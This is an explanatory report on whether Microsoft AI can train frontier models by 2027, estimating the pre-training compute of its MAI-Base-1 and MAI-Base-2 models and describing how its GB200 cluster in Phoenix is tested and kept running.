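# Microsoft's computing power for training its own frontier AI models by 2027

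## What Microsoft promised and how it can be checked

Microsoft AI (MAI) is the division that trains Microsoft's own artificial intelligence models. Through most of the AI boom, Microsoft relied on models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and MAI's models stayed fairly small. In April 2026, the head of MAI, Mustafa Suleyman, said Microsoft now aimed to match the best models in the world by 2027, and that the computing power needed for training was on its way.

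Suleyman said so in two interviews around the launch of a speech transcription model on April 2, 2026. "Certainly by 2027, the objective is to really get to state-of-the-art," he said in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027* (2026), which described the goal as models that respond to or generate text, images and audio. In the Financial Times' *Microsoft launches ‘mid-class’ AI model as compute limits bite*, he conceded that Microsoft was "not able to build models in the very largest scale yet" and said that the computing power to do it would arrive later in 2026. Until then, he said, MAI would compete in the "mid-class range", which he called the best balance of cost, performance and quality.

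The machines were due by the end of December 2026, but the date for the models is less definite. Read strictly, "by 2027" means before the year begins, but Bloomberg paraphrased it as "by next year", and Curry (2026), in *Microsoft Plans to Build Advanced AI Models by 2027*, interpreted it as a plan of 12 to 18 months, which would end between April and October 2027. Suleyman told the Financial Times that his lab's mission was to make Microsoft self-sufficient in AI over "the next two or three years", and to reach the state of the art over the next few. Microsoft also stated an objective, which is weaker than a commitment. The fairest reading is probably that Microsoft planned to have large-scale computing power in 2026 and a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model about as capable as the best available, at some point in 2027.

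That same week he also praised the opposite policy. He told Albergotti (2026), in *Microsoft doesn’t mind following the leader on AI*, that there is "an enormous advantage in being just behind the frontier", because Microsoft can use preview versions of the best models while it develops its own. Albergotti heard "a generous serving of cope" in this. That may be fair, but staying just behind the frontier had been Microsoft's official position a year earlier.

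### From a "tight second" to the frontier

Microsoft chose to depend on OpenAI, and for some years the choice was profitable. It took an exclusive license to OpenAI's GPT technology in 2020 and built GPT into most of its Office programs, as Curry recounts. By April 2025 it had invested $13.75 billion in the company. OpenAI would do the research, and Microsoft would build and sell the products. The contract also capped the size of the models Microsoft could train for itself.

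Suleyman joined Microsoft in March 2024. He had co-founded DeepMind, the lab that Google bought in 2014, and then a startup called Inflection. He brought several researchers with him from Inflection, including Karén Simonyan, who is now MAI's chief scientist. His first job at Microsoft was to run its consumer AI products, including the Copilot assistant.

In April 2025 Suleyman explained why Microsoft was not using its large stock of AI chips to build the most advanced models. He told CNBC, in an interview published by NBC San Diego as *Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models*, that the strategy was "to really play a very tight second". He said that waiting three to six months for others to go first made it cheaper to build a model for a specific use. Building the world's best model first was very expensive, he said, and because Microsoft could already use OpenAI's models,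 it meant paying for the same work twice. He called the strategy "off-frontier", but he also described long-term self-sufficiency in AI as "absolutely mission-critical".

That position was already becoming harder to maintain, because OpenAI had started selling directly to businesses, buying computing power from Microsoft's competitors and designing its own chips. In June 2026, in Decoder's *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, Suleyman argued that Microsoft could not depend forever on another company for what he expected to be the most valuable technology of all time. He also said the decision to build frontier models was made in "the early part of last year", which is about when he was defending the "tight second" strategy in public. The two may not contradict each other, since Microsoft still had a contract to renegotiate, but the overlap is a reason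 to give his interviews less weight than the machines he can point to.

Microsoft and OpenAI signed the new contract in October 2025. On November 6, in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, formed to build systems that far exceed human performance while staying under human control. He added that a new cluster of Nvidia GB200 chips was "now operational". He would not tell Goldman and Kahn (2025) how many chips it had, according to *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*. In Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), he said it would be "a good year or two" before the team produced frontier models. That points to a date between late 2026 and late 2027, so the aim he gave Bloomberg five months later roughly matched his earlier schedule.

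Microsoft then reorganized in March 2026, putting Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive, in charge of Copilot while Suleyman kept the models. *Announcing Copilot leadership update* contains the memos that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Suleyman sent to staff. Suleyman wrote that with the "frontier scale compute roadmap locked, we now have everything we need" to build state-of-the-art models, and promised such models "over the next 5 years". Within weeks he told the Financial Times that he could not yet build at the largest scale. Both statements can be true if the roadmap is a schedule of deliveries. Most of the difficulty in judging Microsoft's progress is in telling how much of the scheduled computing power is already running.

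By August 2026, Ali Farhadi, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, was leading the Superintelligence team. Foley (2026) reports in *Microsoft 2.5* that Farhadi, too, describes self-sufficiency as the long-term mission.

### What it takes to train a model

A language model consists largely of parameters, which are numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. It handles text as tokens, chunks about the length of a short word. During training, software feeds the model a passage, has it predict the next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right token more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. One continuous job of this kind is called a training run. The first and usually largest run, pre-training, produces a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet much use as an assistant. Developers then train the base model further to reason,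 follow instructions and use tools.

Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which divides most of the parameters into groups and sends each token through only a few of those groups. The parameters a token uses are called active parameters. MAI's main reasoning model of June 2026 has about a trillion parameters in total and 35 billion active ones, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, so each token passes through about 3.5% of the model. The arithmetic in a training run grows with the number of active parameters and the number of tokens, so the total parameter count, the figure that tends to appear in headlines, is a poor guide to how much computing a model took.

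The unit for that arithmetic is the FLOP, one operation (such as an addition or a multiplication) on decimal numbers. Large training runs today take more than 10²⁵ of them. FLOPS, with a final S, usually means operations per second, which measures a machine's speed rather than the size of a job. Press reports often confuse the two. Goldman and Kahn, for instance, define the limit in Microsoft's old contract as a number of calculations per second and then treat it as a measure of cumulative computing power.

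This work runs on GPUs, chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. A cluster is a set of GPUs with connections fast enough for them to work on the same run. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format most common in training. One GPU in a GB200 system counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents in that format. Microsoft trained its first foundation model, MAI-1, on 15,000 H100s in 2025. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* reports that the company pre-trained MAI-Base-2 on 16,000 GB200 GPUs in 2026. Those GPUs come to about 40,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 15,000 for MAI-1.

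Companies often disclose the electrical power of their data centers instead of the number of chips. An AI chip, with its share of servers, networking and cooling, draws very roughly one to two kilowatts, so a gigawatt (a billion watts) could supply between 500,000 and a million of them. Microsoft had about 12 gigawatts of owned and leased data centers in September 2026 and planned to have more than 38 by 2032, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *‘Business as Usual’ in AI. Microsoft, Oracle & SpaceX. ARD #161* (Parekh, 2026). Those figures cover the whole company, including ordinary cloud computing unrelated to AI.

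### Three tests

Suleyman's statements mix three things that outsiders can examine separately: the size of the largest single training run MAI can complete, its total computing power, and the quality of its models.

The size of the largest training run, in FLOP, is the most direct test of what Suleyman told the Financial Times, since "models in the very largest scale" can hardly mean anything else. Anyone can work out an approximate total if the developer publishes the active parameters and the tokens, or the number of chips and the days. In Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), the transcript of his June 2 talk at the company's developer conference, Suleyman predicted that the computing power behind frontier models would grow another thousandfold in the next few years. Microsoft's run therefore has to be compared with what rivals are training at the time, because one that would have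 been among the largest in the world in 2025 may be only average by the end of 2027.

A lab's total computing power, in H100-equivalents or megawatts, matters because the big training run is only part of its work. Researchers also test many smaller models to decide how to design the big one, generate data, train the base model further, and start again when something fails. If one large run takes up nearly the whole cluster, most of this other work has to stop until the run ends. The most relevant figure is therefore how much computing power MAI itself can use, which is also what outsiders know least about. The Financial Times notes that Microsoft has to divide its data centers between its own AI work, customers such as OpenAI, and its traditional business software, and that shortages of equipment, power, and labor have delayed new capacity. Suleyman and Nadella briefed the 350 members of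 the Superintelligence team on their "long-term compute roadmap" that week in Miami but did not publish it.

An invented example shows how far apart these two measures can be. Suppose a company called Harbor owns data centers with a million H100-equivalents, rents 980,000 of them to other AI developers, and leaves 20,000 for its own lab. A smaller company, Quill, owns no data centers but rents 60,000 H100-equivalents in one place and uses 50,000 of them for a single 90-day training run. If the chips do useful arithmetic at 40% of their rated speed, Quill's run comes to about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Harbor's lab could reach about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time, and only by using all 20,000 of its chips. Quill therefore trains the larger model, even though Harbor owns far more chips.

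Suppose Harbor takes back 200,000 chips from its tenants, spread over forty sites with slow links between them. Its lab would then have far more computing power than Quill's, but it couldn't match Quill's giant training run because no site would have more than 5,000 of those chips. It could still run many experiments. If those taught it to choose better data, and Quill trained its model on poor text, Harbor might end up with the better model.

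Renting out computing capacity on Harbor's scale is plausible. Parekh notes that SpaceX rents out AI capacity, and Microsoft is one of the world's largest cloud providers. Microsoft could rent a new data center to customers, so the data center is evidence about MAI only if there is some sign that MAI will get to use it.

Suleyman's promise to Bloomberg was about quality, the test that customers care about. It is also the easiest test to appear to pass, because a company can choose its comparisons. Microsoft AI presented seven models at the June conference. It said that its transcription model was the most accurate in the world on average across 43 languages, and that its image model ranked second on a public leaderboard for image editing. The text model, MAI-Thinking-1, scored 53% on SWE-Bench Pro, a hard test of software engineering, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In blind comparisons,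 human raters preferred it to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper Anthropic model. Microsoft placed MAI-Thinking-1 in the "medium-sized weight class".

By Microsoft's figures, MAI was already at or near the state of the art in audio and images two months after the promise. It was still behind in text, the area where scale matters most to Microsoft's ambitions. Suleyman told Decoder that month that OpenAI "still produce the best models in the world" and that they were powering most of what Microsoft did. He told Semafor that MAI was neck and neck with "what was state of the art just a few months ago". That was quick progress for a team that had existed for about seven months, and it put MAI almost exactly as far behind the leaders as he had recommended in April 2025 as a way to save money.

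The three tests need not be met at the same time. Chips have to be installed and working before a large run can start. Pre-training then takes weeks or months (38 days for MAI-Base-2), and further training and safety testing add more time. If the computing power arrived on schedule in late 2026, a model that makes full use of it would not normally appear until well into 2027. If no Microsoft model is at the top of the rankings in December 2026, that is therefore only weak evidence against the promise. Missing machines would be much stronger evidence, because a delay in installing them delays every later step.

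## Estimating the size of Microsoft's training runs

MAI has published enough about its two latest base models for outsiders to estimate the compute used to pre-train them. MAI-Base-1, the model underneath MAI-Thinking-1, took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MAI-Base-2, which finished pre-training in September 2026, took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times as much. The estimate for MAI-Base-1 is probably right to within 10 or 15%, and the estimate for MAI-Base-2 is less precise.

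| | MAI-1-preview | MAI-Base-1 | MAI-Base-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 2025 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Total parameters | unpublished | 962 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Active parameters | unpublished | 34.7 billion | 80 billion |
| Pre-training tokens | unpublished | 30 trillion | about 50 trillion |
| Chips | about 15,000 H100 | 8,192 GB200 | about 16,000 GB200 |
| Length of pre-training | unpublished | about 21 days | 38 days |
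| Estimated pre-training FLOP | none possible | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |

Figures are available for both models' training data and machines, so an estimate based on the data can be checked against one based on the machines.

### Counting from the model

The simpler estimate needs only two facts about a model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Developers routinely use this formula to compare models. For example, the coding startup Magic uses it in a chart in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) to compare its base models with those of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Nvidia.

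The 6 is the number of operations the chip performs for each active parameter when the model trains on a token. Two of these are used to predict the next token. The chip multiplies the parameter by an incoming number, then adds the result to a running sum. For example, if the parameter is 0.5 and the incoming number is 3, the chip adds 1.5 to the sum.

The software then compares the prediction with the real token and works backwards through the model to find which parameters caused the error. For each parameter, this takes two more multiplications, each followed by an addition. One multiplies the error signal by the incoming 3 to find how the parameter should change. The other multiplies the error signal by 0.5 to find how much of the error came from the layer before. Working backwards therefore takes four operations per parameter, which brings the total to six.

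Microsoft AI's technical report on MAI-Thinking-1 lists a number format for each of these three multiplications. The company uses 8-bit numbers to make the prediction and send the error back, and more precise 16-bit numbers to calculate the change to the parameter. Applying the change also takes some arithmetic, but the software does this only once every 134 million tokens, so it adds little to the total.

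In a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count. Half of MAI-Base-1's layers contain 512 groups of parameters, called experts, and each token goes through eight of them. The other 504 do no arithmetic for that token. For MAI-Base-1 the sum is:

6 × 34.7 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Putting in the total parameter count by mistake would give 1.7 × 10²⁶, which is 28 times too high.

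The token count should include repeats, because processing a token takes the same amount of arithmetic each time. Microsoft AI had about 29.2 trillion different tokens for MAI-Base-1 and trained it on 30 trillion, but used some kinds of text much more than others. The model went through the 300 billion tokens of mathematics more than five times on average and the code a little over twice, but trained on only about half of the general web text and 6% of the text in the multilingual category. Code made up 55% of the training. Microsoft AI used no text written by language models at this stage and tried to filter out any that came in from the web.

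After pre-training, Microsoft AI trained the model to handle much longer documents and on more science, mathematics and code, in a stage it calls mid-training. This stage used another 3.55 trillion tokens, which added about 0.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and brought the total to 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The size of Microsoft AI's models is a poor measure of how much computing power it had for training, because the same number of FLOP can train a large model on less text or a small model on more. MAI-Base-1 trained on about 865 tokens per active parameter. Microsoft AI runs most of its design experiments at 100 to 200, which it describes as near the best ratio for getting quality out of a given amount of training compute. It goes far past that ratio in its main runs because a smaller model is cheaper to serve to customers. At 150 tokens per active parameter, the compute used for MAI-Base-1 could have trained a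 model with about 83 billion active parameters, slightly larger than MAI-Base-2.

### Counting from the chips

The other estimate starts from the hardware:

training FLOP ≈ chips × rated speed × MFU × seconds

A chip's rated speed is how fast the manufacturer says it can run without delays. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Model FLOP utilization, or MFU, is the share of the rated speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic.

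Labs calculate MFU in slightly different ways. Microsoft AI divides the arithmetic in one training step by the amount the chips could have done in that time at their rated speed. The time covers everything in the step, including loading data, communication between chips and updating the parameters. The arithmetic covers the large matrix multiplications and attention (the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones), but leaves out minor operations limited mainly by memory. It also leaves out recomputing intermediate results that there was no room to store, which takes chip time but doesn't improve the model.

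Microsoft AI calculates MFU using a rated speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per GB200 GPU, which is Nvidia's figure for 16-bit numbers. Nvidia also advertises speeds several times higher for less precise numbers or for matrices with many zeros, and combining one of these with Microsoft's MFU would give a total several times too big. Much of the arithmetic in MAI-Base-1 used the faster 8-bit format, but Microsoft AI still measures it against the 16-bit speed. This makes its MFU a little higher than it would be against a rated speed that reflected the mix of formats.

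By this definition, MAI-Base-1 ran at an MFU of approximately 20%. The run lost 51 hours to failures and slowdowns, and Microsoft AI gives its goodput (the ideal duration as a share of the actual one) as 90%. If 51 hours was a tenth of the run, the whole run took about 510 hours, or 21 days, and 459 of those hours were productive. That is 1.65 million seconds, so:

8,192 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.20 × 1.65 million ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

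The calculation should use 459 hours because Microsoft AI counts periods of low MFU as lost time. Using all 510 hours at 20% MFU would count the slowdowns as if the chips had been running normally.

A single training step shows where the 20% comes from. Each step covered 134 million tokens, or one 16,384-token passage per GPU. Training on 30 trillion tokens took about 224,000 steps over 459 hours, or about 7.4 seconds per step, so each GPU processed about 2,200 tokens per second. Each token needs roughly 225 billion operations (208 billion from the parameters and the rest from attention), so each GPU did about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a fifth of Nvidia's stated speed.

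The chip estimate comes out about 8% above the model estimate, and attention probably explains the difference. The cost of attention depends on how much earlier text each token has to be compared with, and the formula with the 6 ignores it. In MAI-Base-1, 13 of the 78 layers compare a token with everything before it in the passage, which is 8,192 tokens on average. The other 65 cover only the previous 512. Each comparison takes about four operations on each of 10,240 numbers:

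4 × 10,240 × (13 × 8,192 + 65 × 512) ≈ 5.7 billion operations per token

Training triples this to about 17 billion, just as it raises the number of operations per parameter from 2 to 6. That adds 8% to the 208 billion from the parameters and raises the model estimate to 6.8 × 10²⁴.

The two estimates agree more closely than the precision of their inputs justifies. An MFU of 19.5% or 20.5% would also round to 20%, but would lower or raise the chip estimate by 2.5%. The attention sum assumes that each passage is one continuous text, whereas shorter documents packed together might need fewer comparisons. The two methods are also not fully independent, since Microsoft AI needed the model's operation count to calculate MFU. Still, the match shows that the published parameters, tokens, chips and hours are consistent with each other. A large exaggeration in any one of them would have produced a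 mismatch, unless Microsoft had adjusted the others to hide it.

Attention also accounts for a larger share of the computation in mid-training, where the passages were longer. Most of that stage used passages of 65,536 tokens, for which attention adds about 27% to the arithmetic. A short final phase used passages of 262,144 tokens, for which attention roughly doubles the arithmetic. Including attention, pre-training and mid-training together come to about 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 7.0 × 10²⁴ from the simple formula.

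### MAI-Base-2

Microsoft AI (2026) announced its next base model on October 15 in *Frontier Pre-training at Microsoft AI*. According to Le Monde Informatique, MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active, and it is meant to be the basis of Microsoft's next generation of models. With a training set of about 50 trillion tokens, the model estimate is:

6 × 80 billion × 50 trillion = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

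That is 3.8 times the pre-training compute of MAI-Base-1, with 2.3 times as many active parameters and 1.7 times as many tokens. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. MAI-Base-2 used more than twice that amount, while MAI-Base-1 used less than the threshold.

Of these inputs, the token count needs the most caution, but it can be checked against the hardware. Sixteen thousand GB200 GPUs running at their full rated speed for 38 days would do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, so 2.4 × 10²⁵ is about 18% of the maximum. MAI-Base-1 ran at 20% MFU for 90% of the time, which is also 18%. At exactly that efficiency, MAI-Base-2 would have processed about 49 trillion tokens.

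The ratio of data to parameters is also about as expected. Fifty trillion tokens is 625 per active parameter, and Microsoft AI says its main runs typically use between 500 and 1,000. But that range alone would allow anything from 40 to 80 trillion tokens, so it narrows the estimate much less than the machine time does.

Le Monde Informatique reports that Microsoft raised the utilization of the model's mixture-of-experts layers from 24% to 35%, which allowed it to put experts in every layer, whereas MAI-Base-1 has them in every other layer. The 35% covers only that part of the model, so it excludes attention, and it presumably also excludes time lost to failures. If the whole run had reached 35% for all 38 days, the total would be higher, at about 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for 96 trillion tokens. An average of 18% over the whole period is compatible with an MFU of about 22% while the run was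 going, if the run lost a tenth of its time and attention again added 8%.

The number of chips and the length of the run give a range for the training compute, even without a token count. If the chips averaged 15% of their rated speed, the total would be 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and at 30% it would be 3.9 × 10²⁵. The true figure is very likely in that range, and most likely near the bottom.

Training MAI-Base-2 took about 14.6 million GPU-hours, and training MAI-Base-1 took about 4.2 million. Magic puts the cost of a run about five times the size of GPT-3's at around $4 million, or roughly $2.5 million for every 10²⁴ FLOP. At that rate, the computation for MAI-Base-2 would cost about $60 million. This rough estimate leaves out staff, data and every run except the final one, but it suggests that the price of a run this size did not hold Microsoft back. Getting enough chips into one place was probably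 harder than paying for the run.

Suleyman told employees that OpenAI had used four times as much computing power to train the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol as Microsoft had used to train MAI-Base-2, according to 凤凰网科技's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Business Insider.

We can use the same arithmetic to estimate what a larger run would need. At 18% of rated speed, the 16,000 GPUs that trained MAI-Base-2 would take about 160 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Finishing in 90 days would take nearly 29,000 GPUs. If a cluster of 100,000 ran as efficiently, it could do 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, almost 15 times the compute used to train MAI-Base-2. That efficiency would be hard to match on a cluster six times as large.

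### Why MAI-1-preview has no estimate

Microsoft's figure of about 15,000 H100s for MAI-1-preview covers both pre-training and post-training. The company did not publish the model's parameter or token counts, so the model estimate can't be used. The chip estimate also requires the training duration and MFU, which Microsoft did not publish either.

Guessing how long a training run lasted and how efficiently it used its chips leaves a wide range of possible sizes. Fifteen thousand H100s would do about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in a week at 20% of their rated speed, and nearly 5 × 10²⁵, about 26 times as many, in three months at 40%. Both are plausible ways to train a model. MAI-1-preview's run could have been a third of the size of MAI-Base-1's or twice the size of MAI-Base-2's.

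This leaves two data points rather than three for projecting MAI's progress to 2027. They show a nearly fourfold increase between consecutive base models, but they are too few to tell whether that pace is speeding up or slowing down. MAI's growth in chips is easier to follow, from 15,000 H100-equivalents to about 20,000 and then to 40,000.

### Trial runs and failed runs

The totals so far leave out the trial runs that came before each base model, most of which were small. To test a design change, Microsoft AI trains a series of models of increasing size, which it calls a ladder, and checks whether the change still helps as the models grow. When the number of tokens rises in proportion to the number of parameters, training compute rises with the square of the model's size, so the smaller models take very little. In one comparison of ways to arrange the experts, Microsoft AI used models with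 between 365 million and 2.6 billion active parameters. At 200 tokens per parameter, training all four sizes of one design takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, around a five-hundredth of the main run. Microsoft AI describes such comparisons as day-to-day work, so they may well add up to a lot of compute, but a few dozen of them would not change the total much.

Some trial runs were much bigger. MAI-Base-1 was the fifth generation of its design, and Microsoft AI compares it with an earlier model that had 23 billion active parameters and also trained on 30 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for that earlier run, two-thirds as much as the pre-training of MAI-Base-1. Adding it to MAI-Base-1's pre-training and mid-training gives 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Two other generations of the same size came before that earlier model. If both also trained on 30 trillion tokens, they would add another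 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Microsoft would have used more compute on the trial runs than on the model it released.

Failed runs are harder to account for, since labs rarely disclose them. Microsoft AI reports that the pre-training of MAI-Base-1 went smoothly, and that the model's error jumped several times early on, mostly on code, but came back down without intervention. A run abandoned halfway uses half the compute of a finished one but produces no model for outsiders to count. Any estimate based on released models therefore understates the compute a lab used, by an amount only the lab knows.

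### Reinforcement learning

The other large omission is the training that turns a base model into a reasoning model. Microsoft AI did this mainly with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, software grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. It trained three specialist models from MAI-Base-1, one for science and competitive programming, one for software engineering with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then trained a single model on the specialists' answers and used a lighter round of reinforcement learning to produce MAI-Thinking-1.

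The largest of these jobs used 4,864 GB300 chips, a newer type than the GB200s in the pre-training run. Of those, 4,096 generated answers and 768 updated the model. It would have had to run for about 36 days to use as many chip-hours as MAI-Base-1's pre-training.

However, chip-hours are a bad guide to FLOP here. A model generates an answer one token at a time, and for long answers the chips reach their memory limits well before their arithmetic limits, so applying a 20% MFU to all 4,864 chips would probably overstate the total by a wide margin. Counting tokens is better. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, because there is no backward pass, and training on it takes the usual six.

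Suppose the average attempt is 20,000 tokens long. (Microsoft AI allows up to 128,000 for a single answer.) The system first makes 16 attempts at a problem and drops the problem if it is too easy or too hard. Otherwise it makes 128 more. Generating all 144 attempts would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and training on the last 128 would take about 5 × 10¹⁷. A million problems with 144 attempts each would take about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, or 12% of the compute used to pre-train MAI-Base-1. Ten million would take more compute than the pre-training did.

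The length of the attempts and the number of problems in this example are guesses. Reinforcement learning could have added a few percent to the computation used to train MAI-Thinking-1, or doubled it. When Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2 in October, it had finished only the pre-training, so it was not yet known how much reinforcement learning would add.

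## Running thousands of chips as one cluster in Phoenix

During the pre-training of MAI-Base-1, 8,192 GPUs ran at about a fifth of their rated speed and lost a tenth of their time to faults and slowdowns. MAI needed several generations of the model and its software to reach even that level. After chips are delivered, engineers have to test the machines, connect them, replace the ones that break and keep the rest busy to get a useful training run. This matters for the 2027 target because Microsoft was counting on computing power that was not due until late 2026.

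### One site and one kind of chip

Microsoft AI reports that MAI-Thinking-1 trained "primarily" on Microsoft-owned machines in Phoenix, Arizona, and that its base model was pre-trained on one cluster at one site. That site was almost certainly Phoenix, since pre-training was the biggest job, although Microsoft AI does not say so outright.

MAI first used H100s to train MAI-1-preview and the two earliest prototypes of the MAI-Base-1 design. Microsoft announced MAI-1-preview on August 28, 2025, according to systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)*. After those prototypes, MAI used GB200s for every major pre-training run. It used its newer GB300s for reinforcement learning and to prepare for the next generation of hardware. The GB200s and GB300s are in Microsoft's own data centers.

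The largest jobs MAI has disclosed set a lower limit on the size of this fleet. MAI-Base-2 used about 16,000 GB200s, and the biggest reinforcement learning job before it used 4,864 GB300s. If MAI still had those GB300s in August 2026, it had at least about 21,000 chips of the two newer types, or about 52,000 H100-equivalents, counting a GB300 the same as a GB200.

Microsoft AI used one type of chip for MAI-Base-1 because all the GPUs in a run have to finish each training step before any can start the next. An H100 takes about two and a half times as long as a GB200 to do the same work, so in a mixed cluster the GB200s would spend most of each step waiting, unless the software gave the H100s less work. Identical chips also make faults easier to find, since a machine that runs slower than the others is probably faulty. Microsoft AI adds that using a single site kept the run close to its stored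 data and on racks that engineers already knew to be healthy.

The drawback was a smaller cluster. If MAI still had all 15,000 of its H100s, adding them would have raised the cluster's rated speed by almost three-quarters.

A site can include several buildings, and MAI normally manages each one as its own cluster using Kubernetes, a standard program for assigning work to servers. When a large job spans more than one building, MAI's software treats the machines as one "logical cluster". MAI avoided linking distant sites, which is much harder.

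### Seventy-two GPUs in a rack, 64 at work

The basic unit of the Phoenix cluster is Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs in 18 servers, or nodes. Nvidia's NVLink connections join all 72 GPUs, so each can exchange data with any other in the rack far faster than with a GPU outside it. In MAI's H100 systems, NVLink joins only the eight GPUs in a single server. Data travels between the Phoenix racks over InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers.

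MAI trains on 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and keeps the other eight, which fill two nodes, as spares. The 8,192 GPUs that trained MAI-Base-1 therefore occupied 128 racks containing 9,216 GPUs, and about 11% of the installed GPUs were not training at any given time. At the same ratio, a data center with 100,000 GPUs could use about 89,000 for a single run, so an announced chip count is higher than the number of chips one run can use.

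Spare nodes have to be in the same rack as the nodes they replace, because a node elsewhere would have no NVLink connection to the rest of the group. Using 64 GPUs also suits the model, because the 512 experts in each of MAI-Base-1's expert layers divide evenly into eight per GPU, but would not divide evenly across 72 GPUs.

This split puts a full set of experts in every rack. At each training step, each rack processes its own 64 passages of text, about a million tokens in total. When a token reaches an expert layer, most of its eight experts are on other GPUs, so the software sends the token's data to those GPUs and collects the results. MAI-Base-1 has 39 expert layers, and the traffic crosses the rack again when the software works backwards through the model.

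MAI shrinks the data before sending it, from 6,656 numbers per token to 3,072. Even so, each GPU sends out about 400 million numbers at every expert layer:

16,384 tokens × 8 experts × 3,072 ≈ 400 million

The next layer can't start until the results are back. MAI hides some of the delay by handling the experts in groups, so a GPU can calculate with one group while data for the next is on its way. Some delay remains, so this traffic has to stay on NVLink.

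Traffic between racks can take a little longer. Each rack processes different text, so each calculates different changes to the parameters, and the racks have to combine these changes over InfiniBand to keep their copies of the model identical. Much of this can happen in the background. For instance, the GPUs can send the changes to the last layers while still calculating those for earlier layers.

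### Testing the machines

A new node joins the cluster only after it passes a series of tests, which start with a single machine and then widen. Testing software first runs the node's GPUs, processors, memory and network connections hard for an extended period, because some faults appear only under sustained load. Examples are memory errors, a chip that slows itself down, and a link that repeatedly drops and reconnects (flapping).

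Next, the nodes in a rack exchange data in the patterns that training uses, which can expose bad NVLink connections that testing a single node would miss. Engineers can then group nodes from different racks to test the InfiniBand switches and cables between them. These cross-rack tests occupy many machines at once, so MAI runs them only when installing hardware, investigating a failure or checking the network.

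Microsoft AI says it found several GB200 and GB300 racks with fewer than 16 healthy nodes during testing and left them out of large runs. Each rack in a large run has to supply 64 GPUs, which takes 16 nodes, so a rack with 15 healthy nodes can't be used even though it has 60 working GPUs. The company does not say how many racks it excluded.

Without the two spare nodes, the loss would be much worse. If 5% of nodes were out of order at any time and failed independently, about 60% of racks would be unusable for a run that needed all 18 nodes in a rack, compared with about 6% for a run that needed only 16.

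A node that fails a test, or develops a fault later, leaves the pool. Software tries simple remedies such as a reboot. If those don't work, the node goes to the data center's technicians or the manufacturer, and after the repair it has to pass all the tests again. This stops a machine with an intermittent fault from returning to a big run whenever it seems to have recovered.

Healthy GPUs can also be too scattered for a large run to use. Small experiments share the fleet with large runs, and if each experiment takes a few GPUs from a different rack, thousands of GPUs may be free while no single rack has 64 free. MAI's scheduling software therefore gives each queue of jobs its own preferred racks. Other queues can borrow a rack when it is idle, but the queue that prefers it can take it back.

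### Where 51 hours went

MAI-Base-1's pre-training had a goodput of 90%, so it lost 51 of its roughly 510 hours. Each lost hour idled or slowed 8,192 GPUs, for a total of about 418,000 GPU-hours.

Slowdowns accounted for 18 of the 51 lost hours (35%), the largest share. Training stopped completely for another 14 hours (27%), and repeating work after a failure took 6.5 hours. Those 6.5 hours are 13% of the lost time, but Microsoft AI reports 15%, which would be 7.7 hours. Either one of the figures is slightly wrong or the company calculated the percentage from a different total. The remaining 12.5 hours have no published breakdown.

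The 18 hours measure lost work, and the slowdowns themselves lasted longer. If MFU falls from 20% to 15%, the cluster runs at three-quarters of its normal speed and loses one hour of progress every four hours. At that rate, losing 18 hours of work would take 72 hours.

MAI-Base-1 lost less time than MAI's earlier runs, even though it was larger. Microsoft AI says it first reduced crashes and other interruptions, and then had to deal with slowdowns, which are harder to spot because the job keeps running. It now investigates a fall in MFU as seriously as a crash.

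### How a run recovers

Even reliable chips fail often when there are thousands of them. If each GPU broke down once in five years on average, a cluster of 8,192 would have a failure about every five hours, and nearly a hundred in the time it took to pre-train MAI-Base-1. (The five years are an invented figure.) The problems take several forms:

| Problem | How it shows itself | What MAI does |
|---|---|---|
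| A GPU or node breaks | Training stops | Switches to a standby and reloads the last saved state |
| A network link drops out repeatedly | Training stops or slows down | Takes the node out of use, repairs it and tests it again |
| A GPU runs out of memory | A process crashes, sometimes again after each restart | Clears leftover data before restarting, and limits how many tokens the experts handle at once |
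| A chip overheats or its memory degrades | MFU falls but training continues | Monitors temperature, clock speed and memory errors, and removes bad nodes |
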